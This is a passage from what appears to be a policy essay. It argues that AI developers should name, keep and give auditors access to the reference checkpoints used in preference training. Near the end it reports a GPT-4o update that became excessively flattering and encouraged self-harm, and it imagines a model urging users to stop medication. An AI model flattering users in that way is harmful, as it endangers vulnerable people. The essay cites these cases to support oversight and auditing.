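Open-weight developers should publish the record for every preference stage. They should also publish the reference checkpoint's weights unless they have a specific safety reason not to, such as misuse tests showing that the reference is more dangerous than the final model.

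For some models, this would take very little work. Ai2 would need to add one line to Olmo 3's model card. The Apertus team would need to name its references and, for the larger model, make sure the checkpoint between offline and online DPO is available. Moonshot would need to say whether K3.1 Pro started from the published K3.

The best argument against asking for more is that open-weight developers already disclose far more than closed ones, and new demands might lead some to release nothing. Developers should therefore be asked for the record first, since it gives competitors very little. A developer that won't publish the reference checkpoint could still provide a file of scores for answers that outsiders choose.

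*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) argues that managing the risks of open-weight models will take openness about research, methods and evaluations, "not just weights". A record of the reference checkpoint is a small example of openness about methods.

Because EU documentation rules exempt many open models, pressure on developers will probably have to come from elsewhere. Tse and colleagues point out that much oversight happens on hosting sites, where people search for model cards and download weights. A hosting site could add a field for the reference and link it to the right file. Two voluntary standards, the Open Source AI Definition and the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework, define openness by which components a developer releases and under what licences. Version 1.0 of the definition mentions checkpoints from key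 stages of training as an example of what a release might include, but does not require them. Either standard could list the reference as a component, and the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on a set of indicators, could give a point for naming it.

Developers worried about misuse could release the reference checkpoint gradually. For GLM-5.3, Z.AI first let vetted security partners test the model, then widened access, and published the weights only after its safety evaluations. Developers could release an SFT checkpoint in the same steps, giving auditors access before the public.

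### A norm for closed developers

Closed developers shouldn't have to publish their reference checkpoints, given the competitive and misuse risks discussed earlier. They should publicly name the reference and the order of training stages, give auditors the rest of the record, and let them run both the reference and the trained model on the company's hardware. Beta could stay confidential, since auditors don't need it to publish which answer training favoured.

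Nobody has yet measured how much access to the reference checkpoint would improve an audit of a frontier model, so there is a stronger case for trying it than for requiring it. A developer could test this by giving the reference to only some of its outside audit teams. If those teams did clearly better, regulators would have a reason to require access. The Code's drafters recommended reviewing it about every two years, which would put a review in mid-2027. That review could add the reference to the list of versions that evaluators can use, which would take one more line.

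A scoring service for registered researchers would be a reasonable next step, because a few audit teams can't test every behaviour people care about. Medical researchers, for example, could use a few hundred scored answers to find out whether preference training made a model more willing to diagnose.

### Keeping the reference

All of this depends on the developer keeping the reference checkpoint. If the developer deletes it, nobody, including the developer, can audit it later, and neither retraining nor a file hash can recover it.

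Existing rules require developers to keep documentation but let them decide whether to keep the weights. The Code's safety and security chapter requires companies to keep documentation for at least ten years after a model goes on the market. It also requires them to protect a model's weights from theft until they publish them or the weights are "securely deleted". This is sensible security policy, but it gives developers a reason to delete old checkpoints and no reason to keep them.

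The same chapter requires developers to send the AI Office a root cause analysis after a serious incident, including the factors that contributed to the model's outputs. This analysis may be impossible without old checkpoints. Suppose that, three years after release, a model encourages several users to stop taking their medication. The developer would want to know whether preference training had taught the model to agree with users or had failed to correct a tendency it already had. The developer couldn't answer this directly without the reference checkpoint.

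Developers sometimes also need old versions themselves. Casper and colleagues describe an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering and led it to encourage self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version, which was possible only because the company had kept it.

Ten years would be a natural minimum for references, since companies already have to keep the documents that long. At the storage price assumed earlier, keeping a 7-billion-weight checkpoint for ten years would cost about $42, and an uncompressed checkpoint the size of K3 about $16,800. The only checkpoints developers would need to keep are the starting checkpoint and reference for each preference stage, and the last reference if it changed during the run. They would also need the tokenizer, the prompt template and software that can still load the files.

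Theft is a more serious concern than storage costs, particularly for closed developers, because they have to protect every copy. An encrypted copy kept offline would be much harder to steal than one on a server that staff use every day, and auditors would need it only occasionally. If a developer has to delete a reference, it should first use the reference to score a large and varied set of answers chosen by outsiders. Those scores would preserve the implicit reward for those answers, but they couldn't help with questions nobody had thought of before the deletion.
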